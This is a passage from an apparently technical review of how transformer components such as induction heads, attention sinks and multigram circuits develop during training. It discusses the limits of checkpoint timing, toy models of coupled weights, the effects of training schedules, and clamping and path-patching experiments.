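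If an oversized vector did set off the jump in OLMo 1B, the changes in over 150 heads would depend mostly on that one earlier event, and each head might have changed the same way without the others. The change would still be network-wide, but less integrated than a reorganization in which the heads depend on one another.

### What the gap between checkpoints hides

The two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, or 70,000 training steps. This gap is nearly half as long as the whole training of Pythia 1B, though it looks short on a plot because it is only 5% of OLMo's training run. If the eleven layers that began with no sinks had acquired them one after another, 6,000 steps apart, they would all have finished within the gap, and the two checkpoints would look exactly as they do now.

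Two changes that first appear at the same checkpoint may have happened as far apart as the whole gap before it. Changes that first appear at neighboring checkpoints may have happened almost simultaneously, one just before the earlier checkpoint and the other just after it. Checkpoints can therefore show that two changes happened far apart, if at least one whole gap lies between them, but never that they happened closer together than the length of a gap.

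Treating the jump between the two checkpoints as a stage, and measuring how much of it the changes span, would not show that the layers changed together. The checkpoints would be the stage's boundaries, so every change first seen at the second checkpoint would fall inside the stage by definition. To show that they did change together, researchers would need many checkpoints between 117 and 264 billion tokens, and more than the one run of each model that Xu had. They would also have to rule out a scheduled change in the training settings.

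The same problem affects Pythia 1B at the other end of training. Its first induction heads and first sinks both appear in Xu's data at 6.3 billion tokens, but the previous checkpoint was at 1.1 billion, so either could have formed well before the other. Xu's separate check for background noise included a checkpoint at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The most selective head at that step already had an induction score of 125, far above the threshold of 50, so at least one induction head had formed by then. Xu does not give the number of sinks at that step, but anyone could count them, because Pythia has public checkpoints every 1,000 steps.

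### Induction heads come early, but the same heads may not stay

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a single bump in the loss curve early in training. Attention sinks are another widespread change, and Xu wanted to know whether they form in the same transition as induction heads. The table shows the first checkpoint, in billions of tokens, at which each model reached each milestone.

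| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 30 heads that attend to the current token | 6 | 52 | 20 |
| 30 previous-token heads | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

From the first and last rows, Xu concludes that in the two models trained on DCLM, induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks, measured in training tokens. However, the comparison sets a lower bar for induction, since its milestone is three heads, about 1% of the heads in OLMo 1B, while the milestone for sinks is half of the heads.

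With a lower threshold for sinks, the gap nearly disappears in OLMoE. A tenth of its heads were sinks by 41 billion tokens, and a few already were at 20 billion, the earliest checkpoint available. The formation of induction heads and the spread of sinks were clearly separate events only in OLMo 1B, which had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and still no sinks at 52 billion. The order in the other two models is unclear, although their sinks kept multiplying long after the first induction heads formed.

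The date at which a single head changes also depends on the measure. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, Xu also computed the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which the head's output varies. This ratio rose from 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head showed no sign of induction. The head first passed the threshold for induction at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint, about 12 times as many tokens into training as the end of that rise.

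Even when the induction circuit appears early, its heads can change later in training. Xu compared the heads that passed the threshold when the circuit first appeared with those that passed it at the end of training. The overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. An overlap of 0.33 need not mean that two thirds of the original heads were lost, since two sets of four heads with two in common would have the same overlap. In OLMo 1B, the overlap was low because more heads joined late. In the other two models, strong early heads also dropped out. In OLMoE, the two induction heads that were most selective at first fell in selectivity from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

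Xu then ablated the heads that had dropped out, to see whether they still contributed to induction. At the checkpoint where the circuit first appeared, ablating them lowered accuracy on the random sequences by about 10 percentage points in both models. At the end of training, ablating the same heads made no real difference in Pythia 1B but still lowered accuracy by 4 points in OLMoE.

The heads' later roles explain the difference. All three Pythia heads had become sinks. In OLMoE, one head had also become a sink, and ablating it had almost no effect. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Xu argues that they still perform part of induction, since finding the earlier occurrence is one of its steps. Another OLMoE head had been a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and had never been an induction head, yet ablating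 it lowered performance by 3 points.

These effects are small in absolute terms, because the models got only 4% to 5% of the random sequences right at the end of training. Xu compared each ablation with several random ablations in the same layers, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, only one model has heads that turned into duplicate-token heads.

The network learned early to continue a repeated sequence and kept that ability, but the set of heads responsible for it partly changed. This turnover makes it harder to treat the formation of a circuit as one lasting reorganization. Some induction heads later became sinks, so the spread of sinks altered the induction circuit long after it had formed, even though the two changes look separate in the timing data.

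### Layers and heads that change roles

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, found still more turnover in OLMo-7B, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. They tested its recall of simple facts, with sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", at 40 checkpoints and at the end of training. For each word the model produced, they traced which heads and feed-forward parts had contributed, then sorted these components by how broadly they contributed. A *general* head contributed throughout the sentence. A *relation-answer* head contributed mainly to answers for one type of question, such as capitals, and an *answer-specific* head mainly to answers for individual questions. Another group contributed mainly to the subject and the answer.

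The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 of the 1,024. General heads dominated at first and mostly kept their role, while more specialized heads came later and switched more. Heads in the early and late layers changed roles often, while those in layers 10 to 18 were comparatively stable. This difference between layers would be unlikely if the whole model reorganized at certain moments, although it could still arise if the early and late layers kept changing between those moments.

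Answer-specific heads changed the most. Hakimi and colleagues point out that even between the final model and the last checkpoint before it, only a fifth of the heads that were answer-specific in either were answer-specific in both. But that checkpoint was at step 200,000 and training ended at about step 652,000, so more than two thirds of the run took place between them. The heads may have changed roles steadily over that time or mostly in one short period. Some of the changes may also be small, because a head gains or loses a role when its contribution crosses a fixed threshold.

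The feed-forward parts were steadier. Most were general throughout, though many shifted toward a relation-answer role around the time accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this stability may come partly from their method. They used a much higher threshold for the feed-forward parts, and each part contains so many neurons that it is likely to contribute to almost everything.

The model also learned different kinds of facts at different times. It first answered 80% of the questions about places correctly at step 25,000, but did not reach that level for questions about people's names until step 70,000. This resembles Piaget's horizontal décalage, since the two kinds of question have the same form. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names took longer because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so there are more candidates to choose from.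 This explanation does not depend on when the model succeeds.

Middle layers also stand out in Pythia-1.4B, but for a different reason. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* proves that in attention-only transformers whose weights start close to zero, every layer learns approximately the same associations in the first steps of training. These associations follow from how often tokens appear next to or near one another in the text. Pythia-1.4B is more complicated than the model in the proof, but at early checkpoints its token representations matched the prediction well in all layers, and its attention weights did in all but the first.

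As training continued, the layers moved away from these simple associations, starting with the lower layers. The study compared heads in three of the model's 24 layers. Heads specialized fastest in layer 13, the middle of the three, while those in layer 2 had been slowest to learn the associations. The sample is small, but it suggests that specialization starts in the middle layers.

This is compatible with the finding that lower layers settle first, even though Diehl Martinez and colleagues included the same model in their study. A layer whose heads specialize early can keep changing for a long time, so it need not be the first to settle. The order of the layers therefore depends on whether researchers look at when heads specialize or when layers stop changing.

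It may also depend on the ability. *Start Making Sense(s)* looked for attention heads in Pythia-410M that help distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated". Most of the candidates were in layers 1 to 4 and some were in layers 22 to 24, so they were not concentrated in the middle of the network. Across the Pythia family, performance on this task jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000. For every model but the smallest, these steps were consecutive among the 20 checkpoints studied, so there was no checkpoint between them to show whether the heads near the input and those near the output had changed together.

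## Why components can change at the same time or in turn

Saving checkpoints more often would date the changes more precisely, but it wouldn't explain why two components change together. The components may speed each other up, they may happen to learn equally fast, or a training setting may control the pace of both. Only in the first case is the stage an integrated reorganization. A network with two weights shows the difference clearly, because a short formula describes its whole course of learning.

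### Two weights that speed each other up

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a in the first layer and by a weight b in the second. If the correct multiplier is s, the loss is

L = (s − ab)² / 2

When the training steps are very small, each weight moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the loss:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each equation multiplies the remaining error, s − ab, by the other weight. While b is close to zero, changing a hardly affects the output, so training hardly changes a. As b grows, a grows faster, which makes b grow faster too.

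Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b gives the same right-hand side, 2ab(s − ab). The squares a² and b² therefore always change at the same rate, and a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. Two weights that start equal stay equal. Their product u = ab then equals both a² and b², so

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

This describes an S-shaped curve. The product grows exponentially while it is small and levels off as it approaches s. The time it takes to get from u₀ to u is

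t = (1/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

If s is 1 and both weights start at 0.01, their product reaches half its final value at time 4.6, but it rises from 10% to 90% of that value in only 2.2 units of time. The loss stays nearly flat and then drops steeply, and both weights grow mostly around the drop. This is a small example of an integrated reorganization, because neither weight could grow like this unless the other grew too.

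Weights can also be coupled without changing together. If a starts at 3 and b at 0.01, a² − b² stays close to 9, and training ends with a at 3.02 and b at 0.33. Nearly all the change is in b. It would not move if a were zero, but with a frozen at 3, it would rise almost as before. A previous-token head that finished developing before an induction head began to develop would be in the same position as a.

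### Two pairs that only coincide

Now add a second pair of weights, c and d, which also start at 0.01 but learn a separate task with a target of 1.05. The loss of the whole network is the sum of the two losses:

L = (1 − ab)² / 2 + (1.05 − cd)² / 2

This example is invented, but its numbers follow from the formulas above. No weight appears in both terms, so neither pair can affect the other. The second pair reaches half its final value at time 4.4, only 0.2 before the first. The total loss drops steeply just once, and all four weights rise during that drop. The timing is not enough to tell that a is paired with b rather than with c.

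Freezing a at its starting value separates the two cases:

| | First pair (a and b) | Second pair (c and d) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach half, all weights free | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Product at time 4.6, all weights free | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Product at time 4.6, a frozen | 0.0006 | 0.63 |
| Time to reach half, a frozen | about 6,900 | 4.4 |

Freezing a only delays the first pair, because b can make up for a tiny a by growing to 100. But the delay is about 1,500-fold, so in a training run of normal length the first pair would seem to have stopped. The second pair is unaffected. Clamping experiments on transformers likewise hold part of the network fixed to see what else fails to develop.

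Repeated runs would give weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of four attention heads. If heads a and b started at about 0.003 in one run, they would reach the halfway point at 5.8, while c and d would reach it at their usual time.

Real networks can contain separate pairs like these. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the equations above for linear networks with one hidden layer. They broke the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and the starting weights are suitable, each pattern follows its own two-weight equation, independently of the others. The patterns can all use the same hidden neurons, so a single neuron can take part in several unrelated changes.

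The independence is exact only for those special starting weights. When the starting weights are random, the patterns compete for the hidden neurons, which delays learning somewhat. The formula still came reasonably close to simulations that started from small random weights, including one of a nonlinear network, though Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

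The time a network takes to learn a pattern of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s. It therefore learns patterns of similar strength at about the same time, and a much weaker one later. How clearly they separate also depends on the size of the starting weights. Suppose two pairs of weights have targets of 1 and 0.5. If all the weights start at 0.1, the second pair reaches 10% of its target before the first reaches 50%, so the two rises overlap. If they start at 0.0001, the first pair reaches 90% at time 10.3 and the second doesn't reach 10% until 15.5. The loss is nearly flat in between, so a researcher would see two stages. Both runs have the same tasks, and the pairs are independent in both.

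### Training settings as a common cause

The *learning rate* sets the size of each training step, and researchers often cut it at planned points in training. In *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021) trained several kinds of convolutional network to classify small photographs. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.2 after every 30 passes through the data. To follow a layer, they built a graph linking the images it represented in related ways, and compared this graph with the same layer's graph at the end of training.

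At each cut, the layers jumped toward their final state and accuracy improved. The jump was smaller in the shallow layers, which were already close to their final state. Anyone who treated these jumps as a stage boundary would find many layers changing at once, at a point in training that the researchers had chosen in advance.

Saini and colleagues suggest that the learning rate cuts help the network escape from poor solutions. Alternatively, a high learning rate may keep the weights jittering around a solution they have nearly reached, and a cut lets them settle. Every layer would then jump for the same reason, without depending on the others. Faster movement can't explain the jumps, because a lower learning rate makes each step smaller.

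Raising the learning rate, which is common at the start of training, can make separate components change at nearly the same time just by speeding up training. Suppose two separate pairs have targets of 1 and 0.6, so they reach their halfway points at times 4.6 and 7.2. If the learning rate rises tenfold at time 4, everything after that happens ten times as fast. The halfway points move to 4.06 and 4.32, and the gap between them shrinks from 2.6 to 0.26.

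Four checks can expose effects of this kind:

1. Mark every planned change on the curves, including changes in the learning rate, in the number of texts per step and in the mix of training data.
2. Plot the curves against the accumulated learning rate (the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far) instead of the number of steps. In the example above, this restores the original gap.
3. Take a checkpoint from just before a planned change and continue training two copies, one with the change and one without it. If the components jump only in the first copy, the schedule triggered the jump.
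4. Make the planned change in some layers only. If the other layers jump as well, the layers may depend on one another. Measure this on the weights or with fixed inputs.

The last check matters because a planned change could also trigger an integrated reorganization, so finding the trigger doesn't settle how the components are related. Hoogland and colleagues avoided this issue in their language model by keeping the learning rate constant.

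The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes of the loss into changes in the weights, can matter even more than the learning rate. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that many developers have adopted for its speed. At each step, gradient descent moves a weight matrix furthest in the directions where the slope is steepest, while Muon is designed to move it equally far in every direction with any slope.

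Their theory uses a simplified version of Muon and a one-layer model with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that makes a head's attention add up to 100%. The model has to work out a hidden rule from examples in its input. Each head's contribution is the product of its value, key and query weights, so these factors speed each other up, as a and b do. Under gradient descent from small starting weights, one head grows at a time while the rest stay near zero, whereas under simplified Muon all the heads grow together at the same rate.

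The heads finish at different times because each has its own target. If λ is the variance of the inputs along a head's direction, the product of the head's three factors has to reach about 1/λ. Each factor grows linearly with time t, so the product grows as t³, and the head finishes at a time proportional to λ^(−1/3). An eightfold difference in λ therefore makes only a twofold difference in finishing time. Under gradient descent from equal small starting weights, the same model's equations imply a waiting time proportional to 1/λ², so an eightfold difference in λ makes about a 64-fold difference in waiting time.

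The theory assumes that there are as many heads as input dimensions and that the starting weights line up with the main directions of the data, so each head learns its own direction independently of the others. The optimizer alone determines whether the heads develop together or in turn.

Heads that develop together may even end up with less in common. Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and tested them on steps of −2. The model trained with gradient descent did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, and relied more on one head than on the other. The model trained with Muon, which favors heads developing together, used its heads more equally but did badly on −2, apparently because it had learned the step sizes more or less separately. This result comes from a single toy task.

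### Heads that split along one direction after another

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* analyzes heads with ordinary softmax attention, in a one-layer model that is still simple enough to solve. Each input is a sequence of L tokens, and each token is a list of D random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal:

signal = θ₁k₁* + θ₂k₂* + …

The hidden directions k₁*, k₂* and so on are the same in every sequence, but the strengths θ can vary. The model's task is to pick out the token with the signal. Each head h has a single vector k_h and gives token X_ℓ the attention

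p_hℓ = exp(k_h · X_ℓ) / Σ_j exp(k_h · X_j)

The output is the average of what the heads attend to. The heads have no other connection, so they affect one another only through the error that they share. When D is very large, the course of training depends on a few quantities, chiefly the alignment of each head with each hidden direction, m_hf = k_h · k_f*. These alignments move downhill on the expected loss E:

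dm/dτ = −∇E

In the simplest version, the signal has a constant part and a second part that is equally likely to point either way along its direction. Training then has two phases. When D is 10,000, all the heads start to align with the constant part by about time 1. They separate along the second direction only at about time 10, one toward the positive side and one toward the negative.

The delay comes from symmetry. Identical heads would always receive identical updates, so the heads can separate only by amplifying the tiny random differences between them. These grow as e^(cτ), which gives a separation time of about

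(1/c) × log(√D / η)

where η is the size of the starting weights and c measures how steeply the loss curves downward as the heads separate. A heuristic argument and simulations, but not a full proof, support the claim that the transition becomes perfectly sharp as D grows.

In the first phase, the heads change at the same time but separately. At the start of training, each head's slope already points toward the constant signal, even when the other heads have no alignment. Any one head would therefore start moving in that direction even if the others were frozen.

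The second phase is different. Suppose there are two heads and one direction, along which the signal has an average of zero and a variance of ν. Near the start, the paper's formulas give

E ≈ constant + A(m₁ + m₂)² − B(m₁² + m₂²)

The A term penalizes heads that align the same way, and the B term rewards alignment of either sign. With four tokens and ν = 2, A is three quarters of B. If both heads are free, they move in opposite directions, the A term vanishes, and each alignment grows at a rate of 2B. If the second head is frozen at zero, the first grows at a rate of 2(B − A), a quarter as fast. If ν is below 4/3, A is larger than B, and with the second head still frozen, the first never starts to align. A head that responds to the positive signal attends to the wrong tokens when the signal is negative, so another head has to cover those cases. Separation is therefore at least partly an integrated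 change, although no head receives another's output.

With more hidden directions, the heads learn the one with the largest variance first and then the others in order. The heads tend to split about evenly along each direction in turn, so most of them change at every step. With three directions, eight heads can end up covering all eight combinations of positive and negative sides. The result depends on how the model normalizes attention. In a variant that normalizes across all the heads together, each head tends to learn a single direction, which is closer to heads specializing one by one.

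The number of visible stages in this sequence depends on how far apart the strengths are, as with the two pairs of weights. Each split is a sharp event, and if the variances differ enough, a plateau separates it from the next. But two directions with equal variance split at the same time, so the loss curve would show one stage for two changes.

Later splits do not need earlier ones, even though they happen in order. The loss curves downward along every varying direction from the beginning, only less steeply along the weaker ones, so the heads would still learn a weak direction if the strong one were missing. An earlier split does influence which heads go which way in the next. The order is also repeatable. In a version of the task with images of handwritten digits hidden among noise, each digit had its own characteristic time of specialization, and these times varied less across 100 runs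 as the starting weights became smaller.

A head can also change late because of where the other heads ended up. If chance sends too many heads to one side of a direction, one of them can later cross to the other side and even out the split. On a plot, this would look like one head changing by itself long after the rest.

### How much data each change needs

In all these models, training time and the amount of data rise together, since each step brings new examples. A head could appear late because training is slow to find it, or because the network has not yet seen enough data to justify it. Catteau and colleagues separated the two by analyzing the same task with a fixed set of N sequences. They asked which weights minimize the training loss plus a penalty on large weights,

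(λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

however training might reach them. (This λ is the strength of the penalty, not a variance.) The answer depends on the *sample complexity*, α = N/D, which is the number of sequences per dimension.

When the signal has a constant part and a part that changes sign, the best solution has two identical heads below a certain threshold of α. Above the threshold, the heads point in opposite directions along the changing part. The split grows continuously from zero, but the error curve has a kink at the threshold, which makes this a phase transition in the physicist's sense. If the signal instead varies along several directions of different strengths, each direction has its own threshold, and stronger directions need less data.

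If the penalty is weak, there can be an intermediate range in which the heads differ but have not specialized. Their vectors point in different directions because they have fitted chance features of the data set, but they have the same alignment with every hidden direction. A researcher who dated specialization by the distance between two heads' weights would date it too early.

The data thresholds and the training times turn out to be related. If C is the steepest downward curvature of the expected loss at the starting point, then for the first split

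separation time / log(√D / η) → 1/C

critical α / λ → 1/C

The first limit holds for very large D and very small starting weights, and the second for a very strong penalty. The same curvature therefore determines how much training time and how much data it takes to separate the heads. So heads could specialize in a regular order even if none needs another to form first, because some patterns in the data are harder to detect than others. On this account, a stage boundary is the point where one more pattern becomes worth learning, and two patterns with similar thresholds would share a boundary by coincidence.

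The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous here, but simulations with 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions agreed with the result. The evidence from real text is less direct. Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models on data sets of different sizes, with five runs for each size, and measured how often the strongest attention of the best heads linked a word to its grammatical parent. This score rose sharply over a limited range of sizes, where the error also changed abruptly. But they evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, not after training to convergence, so the speed of training could account for part of the rise. They propose testing this further with controlled runs to convergence.

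Both theories of softmax heads describe a single layer, in which heads can compete or divide up the task but cannot use one another's output. The theories explain how heads could form in sequence even if no head requires an earlier one, but they cannot show whether an induction head in a real transformer can form only after a previous-token head has formed.

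## Testing whether the changes depend on one another

Researchers test for links between the parts of a transformer in three main ways. *Composition scores* compare the weights of two heads to see whether the later head reads from where the earlier one writes. *Path patching* disturbs one route through a saved checkpoint and measures the effect on the predictions. *Clamping* holds part of the network fixed throughout training. It provides the strongest evidence, because it can show whether one part needs another to develop.

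### Composition scores

For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The head attends to earlier tokens whose keys match the current token's query, and it copies their values into the residual stream. An earlier head can affect any of the three. In an induction circuit, the previous-token head affects the keys, because the mark it leaves at "sat" lets the induction head find that position. Researchers call this *K-composition*, and they call the other two kinds Q-composition and V-composition. Wang and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues both use this score:

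composition = ‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ × ‖W‖)

Here W is the matrix that turns what the earlier head reads into what it writes. For K-composition, M is the matrix the later head uses to compare queries and keys. For Q-composition, M is the transpose of that matrix, and for V-composition, M is the later head's read-to-write matrix. The double bars mean the same as in the CKA formula.

The score is 0 if the later head reads from none of the directions the earlier head writes to. It is 1 only if both heads use the same single direction, so real scores are much lower. The two-layer model's stream has 256 dimensions, so two heads with unrelated weights would score about 1/√256, or 0.06. If both heads used the same 32 dimensions equally, the score would be only 0.18.

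A score well above chance means that the weights could carry a signal from one head to the other, but it doesn't show that a useful signal passes between them. A low score doesn't rule out a useful signal either, since a small part of a head's output can matter a great deal. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, compared a similar score with direct ablations in another small transformer. The score picked out the most important connections but was much noisier than the ablations.

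Composition scores can reveal a connection before the network makes much use of it. Hoogland and colleagues used them to trace the start of the induction circuit to LM2, before the circuit's heads showed their later attention patterns.

However, the connection may have had another use at first. Wang and colleagues found that heads 0:1 and 0:4, which both later became previous-token heads, started out predicting simple common sequences. The second-layer heads could have been using the output of that earlier behavior, and the connection could have become part of the induction circuit later.

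### The multigram circuit

One attention head can memorize a common three-token sequence, even one with a gap in it. More complicated multigrams may need heads in both layers. With nested brackets, for example, the model has to track which are still open. Wang and colleagues propose that heads in both layers memorize simple multigrams separately until about the end of LM3. The first-layer heads then lose some of these multigrams and begin to pass information to the second layer, where the heads specialize in more complex ones. They call the resulting group of heads the *multigram circuit*.

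The researchers' first evidence comes from the data-refined LLC based on a one-layer transformer's predictions. A one-layer model can predict only simple multigrams, so this LLC covers only those. Early in training, its values were close to the LLC values on ordinary text, but around LM3 they began to fall relative to them.

The fall was easy to explain for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which helped predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had other functions by the end of training. It was more surprising in the first-layer multigram heads, whose values fell about as much even though ablations showed that they mainly contributed to multigram prediction throughout training. In the second-layer multigram heads, the values rose during LM3 and fell only in LM5, by a smaller amount.

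This result alone doesn't show that the first-layer heads changed. If a second-layer head learned the same sequences as a first-layer head, the loss would constrain the first-layer head less tightly, even if the first-layer head stayed the same.

Better evidence comes from what the heads did at two checkpoints. Wang and colleagues ablated each head and looked for the tokens whose predictions suffered most:

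| Pattern | Head responsible at step 8,500 | At step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "ago" after a period of time, as in "years ago" | 0:0 | 1:0 |
| "than" after "more" | 0:7 | 1:1 |
| Words such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald" | 0:7 | No longer among the predictions that depend most on 0:7 |

The "ago" pattern is the clearest case. Head 1:0 seemed uninvolved in it at the earlier checkpoint. By the end, head 0:0 predicted "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago". Meanwhile, head 0:7 had become involved in brackets, which head 1:5 in the second layer specializes in.

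The composition scores fit this account. K-composition between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and started rising again during LM4. Each first-layer head's scores with all the second-layer multigram heads moved together unusually closely. Over the same period, composition between the multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

To test whether head 1:5 actually used the first layer's output, Wang and colleagues used path patching:

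1. Run the model on sentences with parentheses, replacing the output of every first-layer multigram head with its average. Save what head 1:5 then produces.
2. Run the intact model on the same sentences, but insert the saved output in place of head 1:5's normal output.
3. Compare the loss with that of the intact model.

In the second run, every part of the network except 1:5 receives the normal output of the first-layer heads. Any increase in loss therefore comes from 1:5 not receiving that output. Repeating the test at many checkpoints shows when 1:5 starts to rely on it.

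With nested brackets, the patch began to raise the loss around when the proposed change of roles should occur. With non-nested brackets, it also raised the loss somewhat during LM4, but its effect was small by the end of LM5, when 1:5 could apparently match simple brackets on its own. This contrast makes the result more convincing, because if replacing five heads with their averages had simply disrupted 1:5, both kinds of brackets should have been affected.

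The results are good evidence that some components coordinate, but they do not show that the whole network reorganized. The proposed circuit contains the 11 multigram heads, and the patching results cover only one second-layer head and treat the five first-layer heads as a group. The induction heads were moving away from the multigram heads at the same time, so two groups of heads may have separated during LM4 as each became more tightly linked internally. The boundary of the multigram circuit is also unclear. The current-token head's composition with the second-layer multigram heads rose steeply near the end of LM4 and fell just as steeply early in LM5, and Wang and colleagues do not know what the current-token head was doing.

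None of these tests shows whether the change in one layer caused the change in the other. Perhaps 1:0 learned the "ago" pattern first and made 0:0's version unnecessary. Or 0:0 may have lost the pattern as it took on other functions, which left an error for 1:0 to correct. Researchers could restart training from step 8,500 with the weights of 1:0 frozen and see whether 0:0 still loses "ago". They could then repeat the run with 0:0 frozen instead and see whether 1:0 still learns it.

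### Clamping the parts of an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2024 on a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. Every training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give that character's label. If letters stand for the characters, the correct answer to "A 0 B 1 A" is 0. The labels changed randomly from sequence to sequence, so the model could not succeed by memorizing each character's label.

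The loss first settled at about 0.69 nats, while the model divided its probability equally between the two labels it had just seen. It then dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed. The finished model was right 99.99% of the time and did well on new characters and new pairs of labels.

An induction circuit has to carry out five computations to solve this task:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
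2. It copies that token's content into the current position, so the position of label 0 now carries a mark for A.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to a key, which directs its attention to the correct label.
5. It copies that label to the output.

Singh and colleagues supplied some of these computations in perfect form from the first step of training and let the network learn the rest. To supply the matching, for instance, they forced head 3, the strongest of the eight second-layer heads, to put all its attention on the correct label.

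| Supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token (1) | A similar drop, slightly earlier or later |
| The whole first-layer job (1 and 2) | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label (5, and reading the value in 3) | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
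| The first-layer job and copying | A nearly smooth decline |
| Everything except copying | A smooth decline with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the five computations form three *subcircuits*. Subcircuit A is the first-layer job (computations 1 and 2), subcircuit B is the matching (computation 4, with the reading of queries and keys), and subcircuit C is the copying (computation 5, with the reading of values). In their account, each subcircuit would develop smoothly if the others were already in place, and the interaction between them causes the sudden drop. Earlier work had mostly focused on the matching and assumed that copying was easy.

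The same effect appears in a simple extension of the earlier two-weight network. Suppose that three weights a, b and c all start at 0.01, and the loss is (1 − abc)²/2. Each weight's speed now depends on the product of the other two. Solving the equations gives these times:

| Weights held at 1 from the start | Time for abc to reach 0.5 | Time for abc to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2.0 |
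| One | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Two | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Supplying two of the weights removes nearly all the delay. The last weight starts learning at full speed, so the loss declines smoothly from the beginning. With nothing supplied, the rise is just as fast but looks sudden because it follows a long delay. These results match the transformer only approximately, because supplying subcircuits there also shortened the drop in loss itself.

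This is the most direct evidence so far that a sudden change in a transformer can be an integrated reorganization. But the integration covers only a small part of the network. Subcircuits B and C both belong to a second-layer head, so all three subcircuits can fit in one first-layer head and one second-layer head.

The case has some gaps. The published clamps leave B or C to develop alone but never A, so we can only infer that A would develop smoothly by itself. When Singh and colleagues supplied the first-layer job, they also separated its output from the other information in the stream, which made the task a little easier and could account for some of the improvement. Forcing one part of a network to behave unusually can also lead the network to a different solution. When researchers made head 3 attend only to the wrong label, the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong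 one.

These clamps show that the matching and the copying develop sooner when the first-layer job is already done. Testing whether they would fail without it would require preventing that job from developing. It is even less certain that the first-layer job depends on the matching and the copying in language models, where a previous-token head can be useful by itself. In the character task, such a head has little use until a second-layer head reads its output.

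Changing the task affected the subcircuits separately. Adding more characters to recognize slowed the development of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the sudden drop in loss, so two training runs can have the same delay for different reasons. The main results held for five sets of starting weights.

### Eight heads that can replace one another

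All eight second-layer heads in this model showed some induction behavior by the end of training. To test whether the model needed all eight, Singh and colleagues turned off seven from the start of training. Whichever head they left on, the model still learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model did. It learned fastest with Head 3, which was also the first head to develop in the full model.

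Turning off any one head other than head 3 after training made almost no difference, so the usual method of ablating one head at a time made each of the other seven look useless. But turning off head 3 left accuracy at about 98%, the same as when head 3 was the only head left on, so the other seven could make up for its loss.

The first layer also had redundant heads. Three of them attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The circuit needs a previous-token head and an induction head, but no particular head has to play either role. If researchers freeze one induction head and the ability still develops, they have shown only that another head can take its place. To test whether a stage depends on induction, they would have to freeze every head that could perform it.

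Parallel heads may still affect each other's timing. Head 1 was the second to develop in the full model but one of the slowest on its own, perhaps because head 3's presence helped it. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only head 3 and one other head, it learned nearly as fast as with all eight. The evidence was mixed on whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Head 3 by itself got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads generally did worse than usual on these too, perhaps because the sequences were harder. But head 1 was especially good at copying the labels that head 3 most often miscopied.

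The two induction heads in the language model, which formed thousands of steps apart, could be related in the same way, but nobody has trained that model with one of them turned off from the start.

### What tests on saved checkpoints miss

Ablation after training shows which components the finished network uses, but the network may have needed different ones to develop. In the character task, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the answer before the sudden drop. By the end, removing that direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. An ablation at that point would not reveal any help the heads had given earlier. A network may also come to rely on a component that played no part in how the rest developed, and ablation could make that component look necessary for development.

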